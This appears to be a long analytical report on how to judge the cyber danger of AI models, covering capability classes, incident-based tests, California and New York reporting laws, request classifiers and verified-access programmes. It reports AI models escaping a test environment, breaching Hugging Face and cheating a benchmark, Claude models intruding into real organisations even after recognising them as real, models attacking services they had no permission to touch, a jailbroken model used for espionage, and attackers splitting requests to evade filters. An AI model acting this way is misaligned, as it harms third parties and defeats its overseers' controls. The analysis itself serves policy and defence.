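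The two systems behind the November proposal also differ on this point. The Energy Department assigns a nuclear facility to a hazard category according to what would escape if the safety systems failed, so better filters don't lower the category. Biosafety levels describe a laboratory's equipment, working practices and barriers. Biologists use a separate scale, the risk groups, to rank microbes. They therefore record the hazard and the containment separately, and decide whether the containment is adequate for the hazard.

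AI developers would do well to copy them. OpenAI already does something similar. It first rated Astra Critical, then judged separately that the safeguards reduced the risk enough for release. AISI also tested capability separately, by turning the safeguards off. Under this system, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would share a class, and a regulator would compare each version's safeguards and users with what that class requires. For an open-weight model, the second judgement is mostly a formality, because anyone who downloads the model can remove its safeguards.

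The class would still need a date and a description of the test. Mythos Preview's results changed between versions, and AISI expects better tools and larger budgets to improve on its own figures. The targets also change, and a network that counts as hardened in 2026 may seem poorly defended a few years later. Frontier Model Forum members acknowledge that a skill that is advanced today may later be routine for defenders. OpenAI's thresholds may change soon too. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company said in August it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. If the wording of Critical changes, a later model with the same skill as Astra could be placed in a different class.

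## Using real incidents as the test of danger

Capability tests can only predict harm, and even a good test leaves things out. AISI's range, for example, had no security team. A government could instead call a model dangerous only once someone has shown that it caused harm or helped someone cause it. By that standard, Fable 5 would have stayed online in June 2026, because nobody had publicly reported an attack that used Amazon's bypass.

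Using real incidents to judge whether a model is dangerous is appealing because the test is based on actual harm, which is what people want to prevent. An official who can point to a breached company doesn't have to guess what a benchmark score means for a hospital, and a developer wouldn't lose a product over a hypothetical scenario. Four cases between November 2025 and October 2026 give some idea of how well this test would work.

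### A campaign that people directed

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it calls GTG-1002 had used Claude for espionage. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the group as backed by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. The law firm Paul Weiss, summarising the report, writes that Claude carried out 80 to 90 percent of the operation independently.

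That percentage describes how much of the work Claude did. Claude may have added much less than that to what the group could already do. People chose the targets and approved the main steps. The attackers mostly used ordinary open-source security tools, and somebody had to check Claude's results because it sometimes overstated its findings or invented data. A professional group could probably have run the same campaign with more staff. Claude saved labour, which CJS would count as capability gain, but nobody knows how many organisations the group would have breached without it.

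### Intrusions that nobody asked for

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing them. OpenAI (2026) explains that it had reduced the models' safeguards and given them an exploit-building benchmark in an environment with no direct internet access. The models used a previously unknown vulnerability to get out, then cheated on the benchmark by taking its solutions from Hugging Face's production database. GPT-5.6 Sol took part, along with a stronger research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release and has since deactivated.

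Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from the intrusion, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI's models had also used four accounts on four other services, two of them only to read data. Statements about this access seemed to conflict. Fortune (2026) reported that Modal Labs said the agent had accessed its systems, while Hugging Face corrected its description of the incident to clarify that Modal's infrastructure was intact. Both statements may be true, since an intruder can enter a customer's account without breaking into the service that hosts it.

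OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation, affecting three organisations in all. The exercises required the models to attack a fictional company and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which supplied the test environment.

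| Model | Outcome | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of a company's data | Recognised that the system was real in all four runs, and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Its code ran on 15 real systems, and it used one security company's credentials to go further | Considered the possibility, then wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation |
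| Internal research model | Compromised one company's application after scanning about 9,000 targets | Concluded that the target was real, and stopped |

The newest model behaved best, though Anthropic warns that three accidents are not a controlled comparison. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to operational failures than alignment failures, because the models were pursuing the task it had set them. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an automatically written entry in an incident database, instead attributes the intrusions to a model malfunction caused by the faulty test set-up. Both descriptions are incomplete, because a human mistake made Opus 4.7's intrusion possible, but the model also carried on after it had worked out where it was.

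Counting these intrusions together with GTG-1002 mixes two problems that have different remedies. A developer can deal with a spying group by closing its accounts, fixing the jailbreak and restricting who may use the model, but these measures don't help when the developer is the user. OpenAI tightened its test infrastructure, which slowed its research, and Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. Withdrawing the public versions of their models would not have prevented either company's intrusions. Anthropic says its public safeguards would have blocked the behaviour. If so, the incidents are weak evidence about the risk from its public models.

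The incidents are better evidence of whether real defenders notice an intrusion, which AISI's range could not measure. Hugging Face's staff detected and stopped the intrusion there, but only after the models had reached its production systems. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had noticed nothing, even though the models had used only basic techniques.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

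By some estimates, more than 70 percent of websites use the programming language PHP. A 2024 audit found one of two serious vulnerabilities in it, but work on the flaw kept stalling because PHP's developers could not agree on a fix and knew of no way to use it to take over a server. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports that outside reviews using AI made the full danger clear in August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, the security firm Calif used GPT-5.6 Sol to find a critical flaw. Another firm, Wiz, independently found both vulnerabilities.

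PHP's developers released the patches on October 21, a day early, because details had leaked. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline that day. *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reported that banks in Japan went offline too. By the next day, the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts to exploit the flaws, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked.

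Over the following week, security firms produced very different numbers. GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) lists 209,276 attempts on its decoy servers by October 28 and two successes, both from one address. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported that another researcher recorded 35 successes on decoys he had deliberately made easy to exploit. GreyNoise's count begins on October 21, but *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to October 17. Palo Alto Networks linked an attack on a European government agency to the flaws, then withdrew the claim two days later because it could not confirm how the attackers got in.

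As of October 26, nobody had reported mass exploitation. Two days later, The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) described a smaller, targeted attack. The Israeli firm Dream had found that an attacker with suspected links to China took full control of 25 servers in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea, including three on a network affiliated with the US government. Dream inferred that the attacker had used AI, based on the style of the attacker's code and the tools on the attacker's machines. Those tools included Anthropic's Claude Code and a hacking program set up to use the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi, so it is unclear which model was used for what.

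In December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the alarm had been a real emergency or an overreaction. The small number of known break-ins fits both answers. Perhaps the flaws were too difficult for most attackers to exploit, or perhaps the rush to patch servers and shut down websites removed the easy targets in time. The security firm Trail of Bits built an exploit and kept it private. Its chief executive says the exploit works on ordinary server configurations, which suggests the danger was real.

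### What a count of harms gets wrong

Ranking models by the harm they had done would produce a strange order. Opus 4.7 caused the most serious harm of Anthropic's three models, even though it was the one whose cyber skill Anthropic had tried to reduce. Mythos Preview, despite its laboratory exploits, appears in none of the four cases. GPT-5.6 Sol would be marked down for the Hugging Face incident but get no credit for the PHP flaw, because an attack prevented by a patch produces no incident to count.

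The number of known incidents also depends on who looks for them. Anthropic found three by reviewing 141,006 runs, and a developer that had never checked would have none on record. Near misses are even harder to count. The OECD distinguishes an AI incident, in which a system caused harm, from a hazard, in which it plausibly could have. A test run in which Claude reached the internet but didn't break into anything would have been a hazard, and just as good a warning about the faulty environment, but Anthropic published no figure for such runs. If officials punish companies for the incidents they disclose, companies will have less reason to look for them.

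Attribution also usually depends on the developer. Hugging Face worked out that an AI agent had attacked it but could not identify the model. OpenAI identified it the following week. Anthropic could trace GTG-1002 because the group was using its service. A group that runs an open-weight model on its own computers leaves no usage records with anyone else. A test based on proven harm would therefore fall mainly on closed models from companies that monitor their users and publish what they find.

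Even when investigators know which model an attacker used, they don't know whether the attacker needed it. Claude got into the three organisations by exploiting things like weak passwords, and an older model or an ordinary scanner might have done the same. To find out, someone would have to repeat the attack with other tools. Graders already find this kind of baseline comparison difficult, and they still have to make it if they wait for real harm.

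Waiting for proof of harm can also take months. The earliest of Anthropic's incidents dates from April, and nobody noticed until late July. Open-weight models catch up with closed ones within months, so by the time investigators have proved harm and officials have withdrawn a closed model, attackers may be able to download a similar one.

A clean record over such short periods is weak evidence of safety. If a model causes serious incidents at random, averaging r per year, the chance of seeing none in t years is e^(−rt).

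| Average serious incidents per year | Chance of none in 6 months | Chance of none in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 37% |
| 2 | 37% | 14% |
| 3 | 22% | 5% |

Proven harm can be a good reason to restrict a model, but developers need better grounds for releasing one than a lack of proven harm. A model that would cause an average of two serious incidents a year has a better than one-in-three chance of causing none in its first six months, and its developer may well have replaced it by then. Waiting for even one incident is unacceptable when that incident could be an attack on a power grid.

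### Whether the incidents would have changed a grade or a class

GTG-1002 is the only one of the four cases that clearly involved someone getting past the safeguards of a deployed model. If CJS had existed then, the campaign would have given graders evidence about capability gain and about how long the jailbreak held while Claude worked on its own. Graders would have had to use their judgement to raise the grade, because no axis covers whether anyone has used the jailbreak in an attack. Anthropic's policy also had no level for cyber operations at the time, so there was no capability class to change.

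In the July cases the developers had turned down the safeguards, so there was no jailbreak to grade. The Hugging Face intrusion was still strong evidence about capability. Models working without human direction found new vulnerabilities and used them against a live platform whose source code they could not see, which is close to what OpenAI's Critical threshold describes. However, OpenAI attributes the intrusion to a combination of models, and a class applies to a single model. The prototype may have done the parts that GPT-5.6 Sol could not.

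Anthropic's incidents would probably not have moved any model into a higher class, because they required so little skill. The damage came from a poorly sealed environment and from what the models did outside it, and a threshold for hacking skill does not cover either of these.

Calif was doing authorised defensive work when it found the PHP flaw, so that case involved no jailbreak either. If a criminal had jailbroken GPT-5.6 Sol in July and found the same flaw, graders could have raised the severity for that one output, as Anthropic's draft allows. Today, a jailbreak that finds only the PHP flaw would get CJS-0, like one that finds Log4Shell.

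### What California and New York make developers report

Two state laws require developers of the most advanced models to report some incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives them 15 days after they discover a critical safety incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

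- Someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights without permission, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model uses deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. Behaviour in a test designed to provoke such deception does not count.

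New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and allows only 72 hours for a report.

Most of the four cases fall outside these definitions. A campaign like GTG-1002 would count only if it reached California's threshold for a catastrophe, for instance by causing over $1 billion in damage. The attack on 25 servers fell far short of that. The Hugging Face intrusion looks like a loss of control, but it injured nobody, so it would have to qualify as deception, which a lawyer could argue either way. OpenAI designed the test to measure exploit building, not to provoke an escape, which favours reporting, but exploiting a software flaw is not obviously a way of deceiving a developer. Anthropic's incidents fit the definition even less well, because Claude went out through a connection that was already open.

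California's deadline also runs from discovery, so it gives companies no reason to look for incidents. Anthropic began its review on July 23, had identified all three incidents by the next day, contacted the organisations on July 27 and published its account on July 30. If the law had applied, this timing would have been well within the 15-day limit, even though the first intrusion was about three months old.

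New York's deadline would give officials a better chance to limit the damage, but reports that companies write within three days will often be incomplete or wrong. Hugging Face did not know at first whose model had attacked it. OpenAI added the four other accounts a week after its first announcement, and Palo Alto Networks' claim about the government agency lasted only two days. An early report is still useful as a warning, but only the corrected version is reliable enough to use as data.

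### Checking severity grades against incidents

Security teams learned from records of real attacks that CVSS was a poor guide to which flaws attackers would exploit, and EPSS now uses such records as its data. CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws suits this purpose because a flaw qualifies once attackers have used it, even if they did little damage. CISA added both PHP flaws on October 26, five days after their publication, when almost no known attack had succeeded.

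California's threshold is so much higher that the state may receive no reports about cyberattacks in most years. Researchers won't see the reports it does receive, because the law exempts those reports from public-records requests and the state will publish only an anonymised, combined summary once a year, starting in 2027. The summary could show that incidents are becoming more common, but nobody could use it to check the grade of a particular jailbreak.

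Developers have far more material. The malware catalogue Malpedia tags Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse with 37 group labels, so one company can come across dozens of cases. To be useful for grading, each case would need to be linked to any jailbreak involved and to the score graders gave that jailbreak before they knew about the attack. The record should also include how long the jailbreak worked, how many people knew about it and what the attackers achieved. The data would also have to cover jailbreaks that nobody misused, because otherwise researchers could not calculate how often jailbreaks with a given grade are used in attacks.

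Checking the scale would require many of these records. Suppose attackers use 10 percent of CJS-2 jailbreaks and 20 percent of CJS-3 jailbreaks. Researchers would need about 200 jailbreaks at each level for a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference, by a standard statistical calculation. If the true rates were 2 and 4 percent, they would need more than 1,100 at each level. The lower rates may be more realistic, since attackers had exploited only about 2 percent of the Microsoft flaws in the comparison of scoring systems. One company is unlikely to have that many jailbreaks, so developers would have to pool their records and grade them by the same rules.

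How quickly a developer responds to a grade also distorts the data. Suppose a developer fixes a CJS-4 jailbreak within a day, during which attackers use it twice, and leaves a CJS-2 jailbreak open for 60 days, during which they use it six times. The raw count makes the CJS-2 jailbreak look three times as dangerous, even though attackers used the CJS-4 jailbreak 20 times as often per day of exposure. Without a correction for exposure time, serious jailbreaks would look harmless in the data of a company that fixed them quickly.

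Graders could make checkable predictions well before they have hundreds of cases. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee et al., 2026) makes nine falsifiable predictions about how such an attack may occur. A developer could do this on a smaller scale by attaching to every grade the probability that someone will use the jailbreak in an attack within 30 days, given the planned fix. If it had assigned 10 percent to each of 50 jailbreaks and later found attacks using 20 of them, outsiders would have good reason to distrust its grades.

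## Drawing the line between requests and between users

A capability class doesn't distinguish between a bank's security team and a thief using the same model, and a government that waits for proven harm may act too late. A developer could instead offer both the same strong model and decide what the model will do based on each request and who sent it. The developer would not have to separate offensive from defensive skill inside the model, which nobody has managed in a strong model. But it would have to recognise harmful requests and dishonest customers, and it will sometimes make mistakes with each.

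### Anthropic's four categories of request

Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests to Fable 5 into four categories, and its classifiers are supposed to treat each category differently. Penetration testing, one of the examples in the table, means trying to break into a client's systems with the client's permission.

| Category | Examples | Anthropic's reason | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
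| Prohibited | Writing malware, sabotaging power or water systems, hiding an intrusion, removing stolen data | Attackers gain far more than defenders, and the harm could be very great | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, finding flaws that other models miss | Professionals do this every day, but it imitates an attack | Block for now |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools also find | It helps defence more than attack | Allow much of it, block a large fraction out of caution |
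| Benign | Secure coding, fixing known flaws, analysing logs, taking malware apart to study it | It improves security with little or no chance of abuse | Allow |

Some prohibited work has defensive uses. For example, security teams regularly try to evade their own detection software to test it. Anthropic acknowledges this but still blocks such requests, because the techniques could do great harm and attackers often use them. The line between prohibited and benign work is also awkward in places. Taking malware apart is benign and debugging it is prohibited, but an analyst may have to get a broken sample running before studying it.

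Honest and criminal work look most alike in the high-risk category. A penetration tester breaks in, gains more privileges and moves from machine to machine, just as an intruder would. Anthropic writes that the difference lies in who is doing the work and under what authority. The classifiers can't verify identity or authority, so Anthropic expects to block this category until it has better ways to give access only to people it knows are legitimate.

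The two results of Amazon's bypass fall into different categories under the scheme Anthropic published after the June dispute. The search for vulnerabilities was low-risk dual use if weaker models could find the same ones, as Anthropic reported. Exploit development is high-risk, and Anthropic lists no exception for exploits that other models can write. So the classifiers were arguably supposed to block the exploit code, even though the jailbreak would score zero on CJS if the code gave attackers nothing new.

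### Blocking only the flaws that other models miss

Vulnerability finding is the hardest case, because the line between low and high risk depends on what other widely available models can find. Anthropic calls a search for flaws those models can't find "high-uplift vulnerability finding" and wants to block it.

Blocking all searches for flaws would remove a central part of defensive work. Security professionals have long held that defenders gain more than attackers when someone finds a flaw and reports it responsibly, and Anthropic notes that the US government agrees. However, Anthropic does not want attackers to have a model that reliably finds very complex flaws that usually only top experts can identify.

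The rule is hard to apply because nobody knows how difficult a flaw is to find until someone finds it. A user who asks Fable 5 to check a program sends the same request whether the program contains an elementary mistake or one that experts have missed for 20 years. A classifier that sees only the request has to estimate the difficulty from clues, such as how much scrutiny the software has already had. The answer provides more evidence, but the classifier would still need information about whether other models could have produced it.

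The rule also withholds the discoveries that software maintainers would most like to hear about before attackers do. When a classifier blocks a search, Claude Opus 4.8 takes over, so the maintainer learns only about flaws that any attacker with Opus 4.8 could also find. Anthropic's caution makes sense for a stranger, who might sell a flaw instead of reporting it, but much less for the person responsible for fixing it, and the classifier can't distinguish between the two.

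### The safety margin

A classifier has to turn its estimate of danger into a decision. Suppose it scores each request from 0 to 100, and most harmful requests score above 70. The developer could block everything above 70, but some harmful requests would look milder than they are and get through. Blocking everything above 40 would catch more of them, but it would also block many legitimate requests that score between 40 and 70.

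Anthropic calls this extra band the safety margin. A request must look very clearly safe to get through, so the margin includes some benign requests and many low-risk dual-use ones. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

The downside of the margin depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all requests that are malicious. As a hypothetical example, suppose people send 100,000 cyber requests, of which 100 are malicious. The classifier catches 99 percent of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 2 percent of the rest.

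| | Malicious | Legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 99 | 1,998 |
| Answered | 1 | 97,902 |

The classifier is very accurate by ordinary standards, yet about 95 percent of the requests it blocks are legitimate. In general:

share of blocked requests that are malicious = p·c / (p·c + (1 − p)·f)

Here p is the base rate, c is the share of malicious requests that the classifier catches, and f is the share of legitimate requests that it wrongly blocks. In the example, 4.7 percent of blocked requests are malicious. If 10 percent of all requests were malicious, that figure would be about 85 percent. A single block is therefore poor evidence that a user is a criminal, and a company that closed accounts after one block would mostly be closing honest people's accounts.

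The classifier wrongly blocks about 20 legitimate requests for each malicious one it stops, so it does more good than harm only if stopping a malicious request prevents more than 20 times the harm a wrong block causes. That is easy to believe when the request would otherwise lead to an attack on a hospital, but less so when most malicious requests come from beginners who could have found the answer in a textbook. Wrong blocks also do less harm with Fable 5, because the user gets an answer from a weaker model instead of a refusal.

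As the margin widens, each additional malicious request stopped comes with more wrongly blocked legitimate ones. Suppose a narrower margin would have caught 95 of the 100 malicious requests and wrongly blocked 0.5 percent of the legitimate ones, or about 500. Moving to the wider margin stops 4 more malicious requests and about 1,500 more legitimate ones, or about 375 wrong blocks for each additional malicious request stopped. A developer that looks only at the average of 20 wrong blocks per malicious request stopped could keep widening the margin long after it stopped being worthwhile.

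### What the 2026 tests measured

OpenAI has measured how often its models carry out requests for advanced security work, including building chains of exploits and bypassing login systems. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compares ordinary access with the two tiers of Daybreak, the company's programme for vetted defenders. Daybreak Blue covers defensive work such as code review, and Daybreak Red covers work that imitates attackers.

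| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

The test cannot show which model responded better, because the right response depends on who sent the request. GPT-5.6 Sol's over-blocking rate would have been 98.5 percent if authorised testers had sent all these requests, and GPT-5.6-Cyber's rate of harmful compliance would have been 95 percent if criminals had sent them.

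Daybreak Blue differs only slightly from ordinary access. It removes the outer safeguards that screen requests to GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model still refuses most advanced work because of its training. OpenAI had to train a separate model to change that.

Evidence about over-blocking of more routine defensive work is thinner. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders were running into high refusal rates across the leading models, but gave no figure. Anthropic reported early on that fewer than 5 percent of Fable 5 sessions triggered the switch to Opus 4.8. This doesn't show that over-blocking is rare, because the figure includes sessions that the classifiers were right to interrupt and is a share of all sessions, most of which probably have nothing to do with security. If one session in ten touched on a subject the classifiers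 cover, the switch could have affected up to half of those sessions.

The clearest evidence on harmful compliance is still OpenAI's jailbreak tests, in which GPT-6 Astra complied with 8.5 percent of the requests and GPT-5.6 Sol with 41 percent. These rates should be far higher than the rate for ordinary malicious requests, because the testers were trying to get past the safeguards. They also can't be combined with the over-blocking figures in the base-rate formula, which requires both error rates for one classifier on the same kind of traffic.

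### Judging what a request would do

A user can lie about the purpose of a request. In February 2026 Irregular proposed ignoring the stated purpose and judging only the technical content. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) begins with two requests for identical actions that differ only in their opening words. Three leading models refused one and carried out the other.

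To find better grounds for a decision, security experts wrote harmless, dual-use and malicious requests and labelled them without regard to stated intent. They then looked for pairs that seemed alike but deserved different treatment, and revised their criteria until they could distinguish the requests in each pair. They ended up with five dimensions. The last column of the table gives their ratings for a request to search a company's cloud storage for files likely to contain passwords, copy them, and delete the activity logs.

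| Dimension | What it measures | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive Action Contribution | How much of an attack the model would carry out | Meaningful |
| Offensive Risk | How much harm the attack could do | Medium |
| Technical Complexity | How much expertise the answer would take | Low to moderate |
| Defensive Benefit | How much the answer could improve security | Limited |
| Expected Frequency for Legitimate Users | How often honest users ask for this | Low |

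An auditor might occasionally need to look for exposed passwords, but would rarely also need to delete the logs. The ratings therefore support refusing the request, even though carrying it out takes little skill and the request mentions no crime.

Small additions to a request can greatly increase how much a model contributes to an attack. Checking private code for typing errors contributes nothing, and looking for common vulnerabilities contributes a little. Writing exploits for whatever it finds is a meaningful contribution. If the model must then also find computers running the software and attack them, it carries out nearly the whole attack.

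The framework also distinguishes between requests that standard catalogues of hacking techniques group together. For example, one person asks how to make a script run whenever someone logs in to a Windows computer, and another asks how to make software start when a Cisco network device boots. Both techniques could help an intruder keep access after a restart. But administrators routinely set up Windows login scripts, and antivirus software will probably detect a malicious one. The Cisco request is rarer, requires expertise and concerns equipment on which intrusions are harder to detect, so the experts rated it riskier.

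The framework leaves the developer to choose which requests to allow. Linder and colleagues sketch a strict policy under which a model answers a request only if its risk is low and its defensive benefit is at least moderate. The model would then refuse even the Windows request, since the experts rated its defensive benefit as negligible. A policy that uses all five dimensions could allow that request because it is common and needs little expertise. Whichever policy it chooses, a developer using the framework has to state what it is giving up.

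Irregular and Anthropic both weigh what attackers gain against what defenders gain, but they use different baselines. Anthropic's rule for vulnerability finding depends on what other models can do, so the line moves when those models improve. Irregular measures complexity by the human experience a task requires, from none to more than ten years, which gives a more stable rating. But a developer that relied on this rating could keep refusing expert-level work even after everyone had access to a model that does it.

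Expert labels also have problems. The experts disagreed about whether one way of extracting login data required an apprentice or a more experienced practitioner. They also drew on their own careers to estimate how often honest users make a given request. Linder and colleagues would rather use real usage data, and they suggest adding the frequency of malicious use, since the ratio between the two frequencies may matter more than either alone. This ratio is the base rate for a single kind of request, and it would let a developer set a wide margin only where attackers make up a large share of the people asking.

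### What the content of a request cannot reveal

Two people can send the same request to test the same company's login page, one with a signed contract and the other without. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*, a help page for customers, defines cyber abuse to include dual-use work "without proper authorization, or in excess of granted authorization". By that definition, whether the request is abuse depends on a contract that the model has not seen and cannot infer from the wording of the request.

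Irregular's approach is right to give little weight to a user's claim of permission, because a criminal can make the same claim. But ignoring the claim still leaves the AI developer without knowing whether the user has permission. The developer could require evidence, for instance by having the user place a code on a website to prove they control it. That would work for a live system with a clear owner, but it would do little for open-source software, which anyone may download and search for flaws. In that case, the question is what the user will do with a flaw they find.

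Attackers can also split harmful work into requests that each look innocent, a tactic Linder and colleagues call request segmentation. Stealing data might involve listing files, copying a folder and clearing old logs, all of which administrators do routinely. Each request on its own would score low for its contribution to an attack. Linder and colleagues cite the GTG-1002 espionage campaign as a case in which minor requests added up to a serious operation, and for this reason they call their own framework "necessary but not sufficient".

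A developer can partly solve this by examining a whole conversation or an account's history. An attacker can respond by spreading the work over several accounts, or over models from different companies, so that no single developer sees enough of it. Irregular's framework also gives the same rating to a model that writes code for a user and one that runs the code itself, though a developer might want to permit only the writing. A person would then have to run the code at each step of an attack, which would slow an attacker down but also make an agent much less useful to a defender.

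### Verified access

Developers can find out about the user instead. With verified access, a customer proves its identity and describes its work, and the developer then loosens the safeguards for that customer. This supplies some of the information a request lacks. It also ties requests to one known customer, which makes it harder to hide an attack by splitting it up and gives investigators someone to question.

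OpenAI controls access to both Daybreak tiers with identity checks, account security, monitoring, limits on approved uses and legal attestations. Organisations and individuals can apply. OpenAI recommends Blue for most defenders, including those who look for vulnerabilities or test patches, and Red for teams that develop exploits or simulate attacks.

When GPT-5.5 was the current model, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards still blocked even verified users from stealing credentials, deploying malware and exploiting other people's systems. It has since loosened the limits for its most trusted users. In one of OpenAI's August examples, GPT-5.6-Cyber wrote a tool that gets past a password prompt on Apple computers and decrypts a browser's stored login data. GPT-5.5-Cyber and both versions of GPT-5.6 Sol refused to write it.

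Anthropic began with a small group of partners in Project Glasswing. In October 2026 it folded that project into a larger Cyber Verification Program with three access tiers, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026). *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that Google started offering vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without cyber safeguards through its Fairwind program. All three companies now give the public a restricted model and selected defenders a less restricted one.

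Verification can reduce over-blocking without weakening the safeguards for everyone else. In the earlier example, suppose verified users send 80 percent of the legitimate requests and the classifier no longer screens those requests. Wrong blocks fall from 1,998 to about 400. If all the malicious requests come from unverified users, the classifier still stops 99 of them.

### GPT-6 Cyber

On November 5, 2026, OpenAI released a version of GPT-6 Astra for verified users that it had trained to find and exploit vulnerabilities. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as looking for exploitable flaws "while staying within the scope that researchers set". It is OpenAI's fourth cybersecurity model of the year.

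OpenAI puts both GPT-6 Cyber and Astra in its Critical class for cybersecurity but offers them to different groups. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls Astra the most capable model the company has ever broadly deployed. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that paying ChatGPT customers would get Astra within days of its launch, while a small group of trusted testers would get its most powerful cyber capabilities. GPT-6 Cyber went first to selected customers in Daybreak Red, and the rest of that tier was to follow over the coming weeks. Since both models are in the same capability class, the difference in access comes from which requests each model will fulfill.

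Astra often refuses the kind of work that GPT-6 Cyber exists to do. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance*, quotes OpenAI's claim that the new model does better than Astra on most cyber tasks "even when Astra does not refuse the request". This implies that the models differ in skill as well as in how often they refuse. According to Riley, Irregular found a smaller difference in skill, judging the two models broadly comparable except on long tasks with many steps, where GPT-6 Cyber was stronger.

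If Irregular is right, Astra already has most of the capabilities OpenAI is keeping from the public, behind its safeguards. A deep jailbreak could then give an attacker much of what verification is meant to protect. OpenAI's previous pair of models is consistent with this. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed far more requests than GPT-5.6 Sol, but Sol did better on one of OpenAI's exploit-building tests with the standard limit on steps, and wrote better vulnerability reports.

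Researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to exploit 948 flaws in Linux, 588 of them previously unknown, which shows what a verified customer could do with the model. Shao explains that the exploits could let someone with an ordinary account on a machine take full control of it. In July, a similar study with GPT-5.6 Sol had produced less than a fifth as many exploits. Maintainers can fix the flaws because the researchers reported them, but a dishonest customer with the same access could have kept them secret.

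OpenAI therefore added controls for this model. By default, requests through its programming interface must come from approved networks, and customers must meet stricter identity and account security requirements. Johnson also reports more frequent checks with OpenAI when someone asks for high-risk behaviour, and additional monitoring for rule-breaking by the model.

The last of these matters because an honest, verified customer can still have an AI agent that exceeds its authorisation. OpenAI tested for this much as it had with Astra, by placing poorly protected services within the model's reach that it had no permission to touch. GPT-5.6-Cyber attacked them in 5.51 percent of runs and GPT-6 Cyber in 0.07 percent. When OpenAI added its usual safety instructions, it observed no such attacks by GPT-6 Cyber. Vetting the customer could not have prevented these attacks, because it was the model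 that exceeded the authorisation.

### Mistaken approvals and stolen accounts

Verification moves some of the risk from the classifier to the people who approve accounts. Suppose attackers send 5 of the 100 malicious requests through verified accounts that nothing else screens. All 5 get through, as does about 1 of the remaining 95, so about 6 malicious requests succeed instead of 1, even though vetting kept 95 percent of the malicious traffic out of verified accounts. A verification programme has to be about as accurate as the classifier it replaces, or have monitoring good enough to catch what the vetting missed.

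A company can also pass every check and later do something its vetters did not expect. A genuine security firm may have a dishonest employee or attack a system outside its contract. In June, White House officials suspected that a group linked to China had used Mythos, even though Anthropic was giving it only to chosen partners.

Stolen accounts become a bigger worry as a programme grows. Suppose each account has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being stolen in a year, independently of the others.

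| Verified accounts | Chance that attackers steal at least one in a year |
|---|---|
| 20 | 2% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 2,000 | 86% |

The 1-in-1,000 chance is invented, but the growth explains why a developer might start with a few customers and add more as its monitoring improves. Since September 2026, OpenAI has required individual Daybreak users to log in with a hardware security key, a small device that prevents a thief who tricks a user into revealing a password from logging in with the password alone. Restricting requests to approved networks adds another obstacle. Neither measure would do much to stop an employee who misuses the access or an intruder who already controls the employee's computer.

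Monitoring could catch some of these cases, but defenders have reason to dislike it because their requests may contain a client's private code or describe unfixed flaws. In late October, OpenAI told Daybreak Blue users with personal accounts that it would use their sessions to improve its models, including safeguards against misuse, even if they had opted out of sharing data. Some feared that OpenAI would train a competitor to their businesses. Fouad Matin, a safety lead at OpenAI, told Johnson that users could still opt out of model training and that the company would use the data only to prevent abuse. A security firm that doubts such assurances may avoid using the model for its most sensitive work, even though no other model could help it as much.

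### Who gets left out

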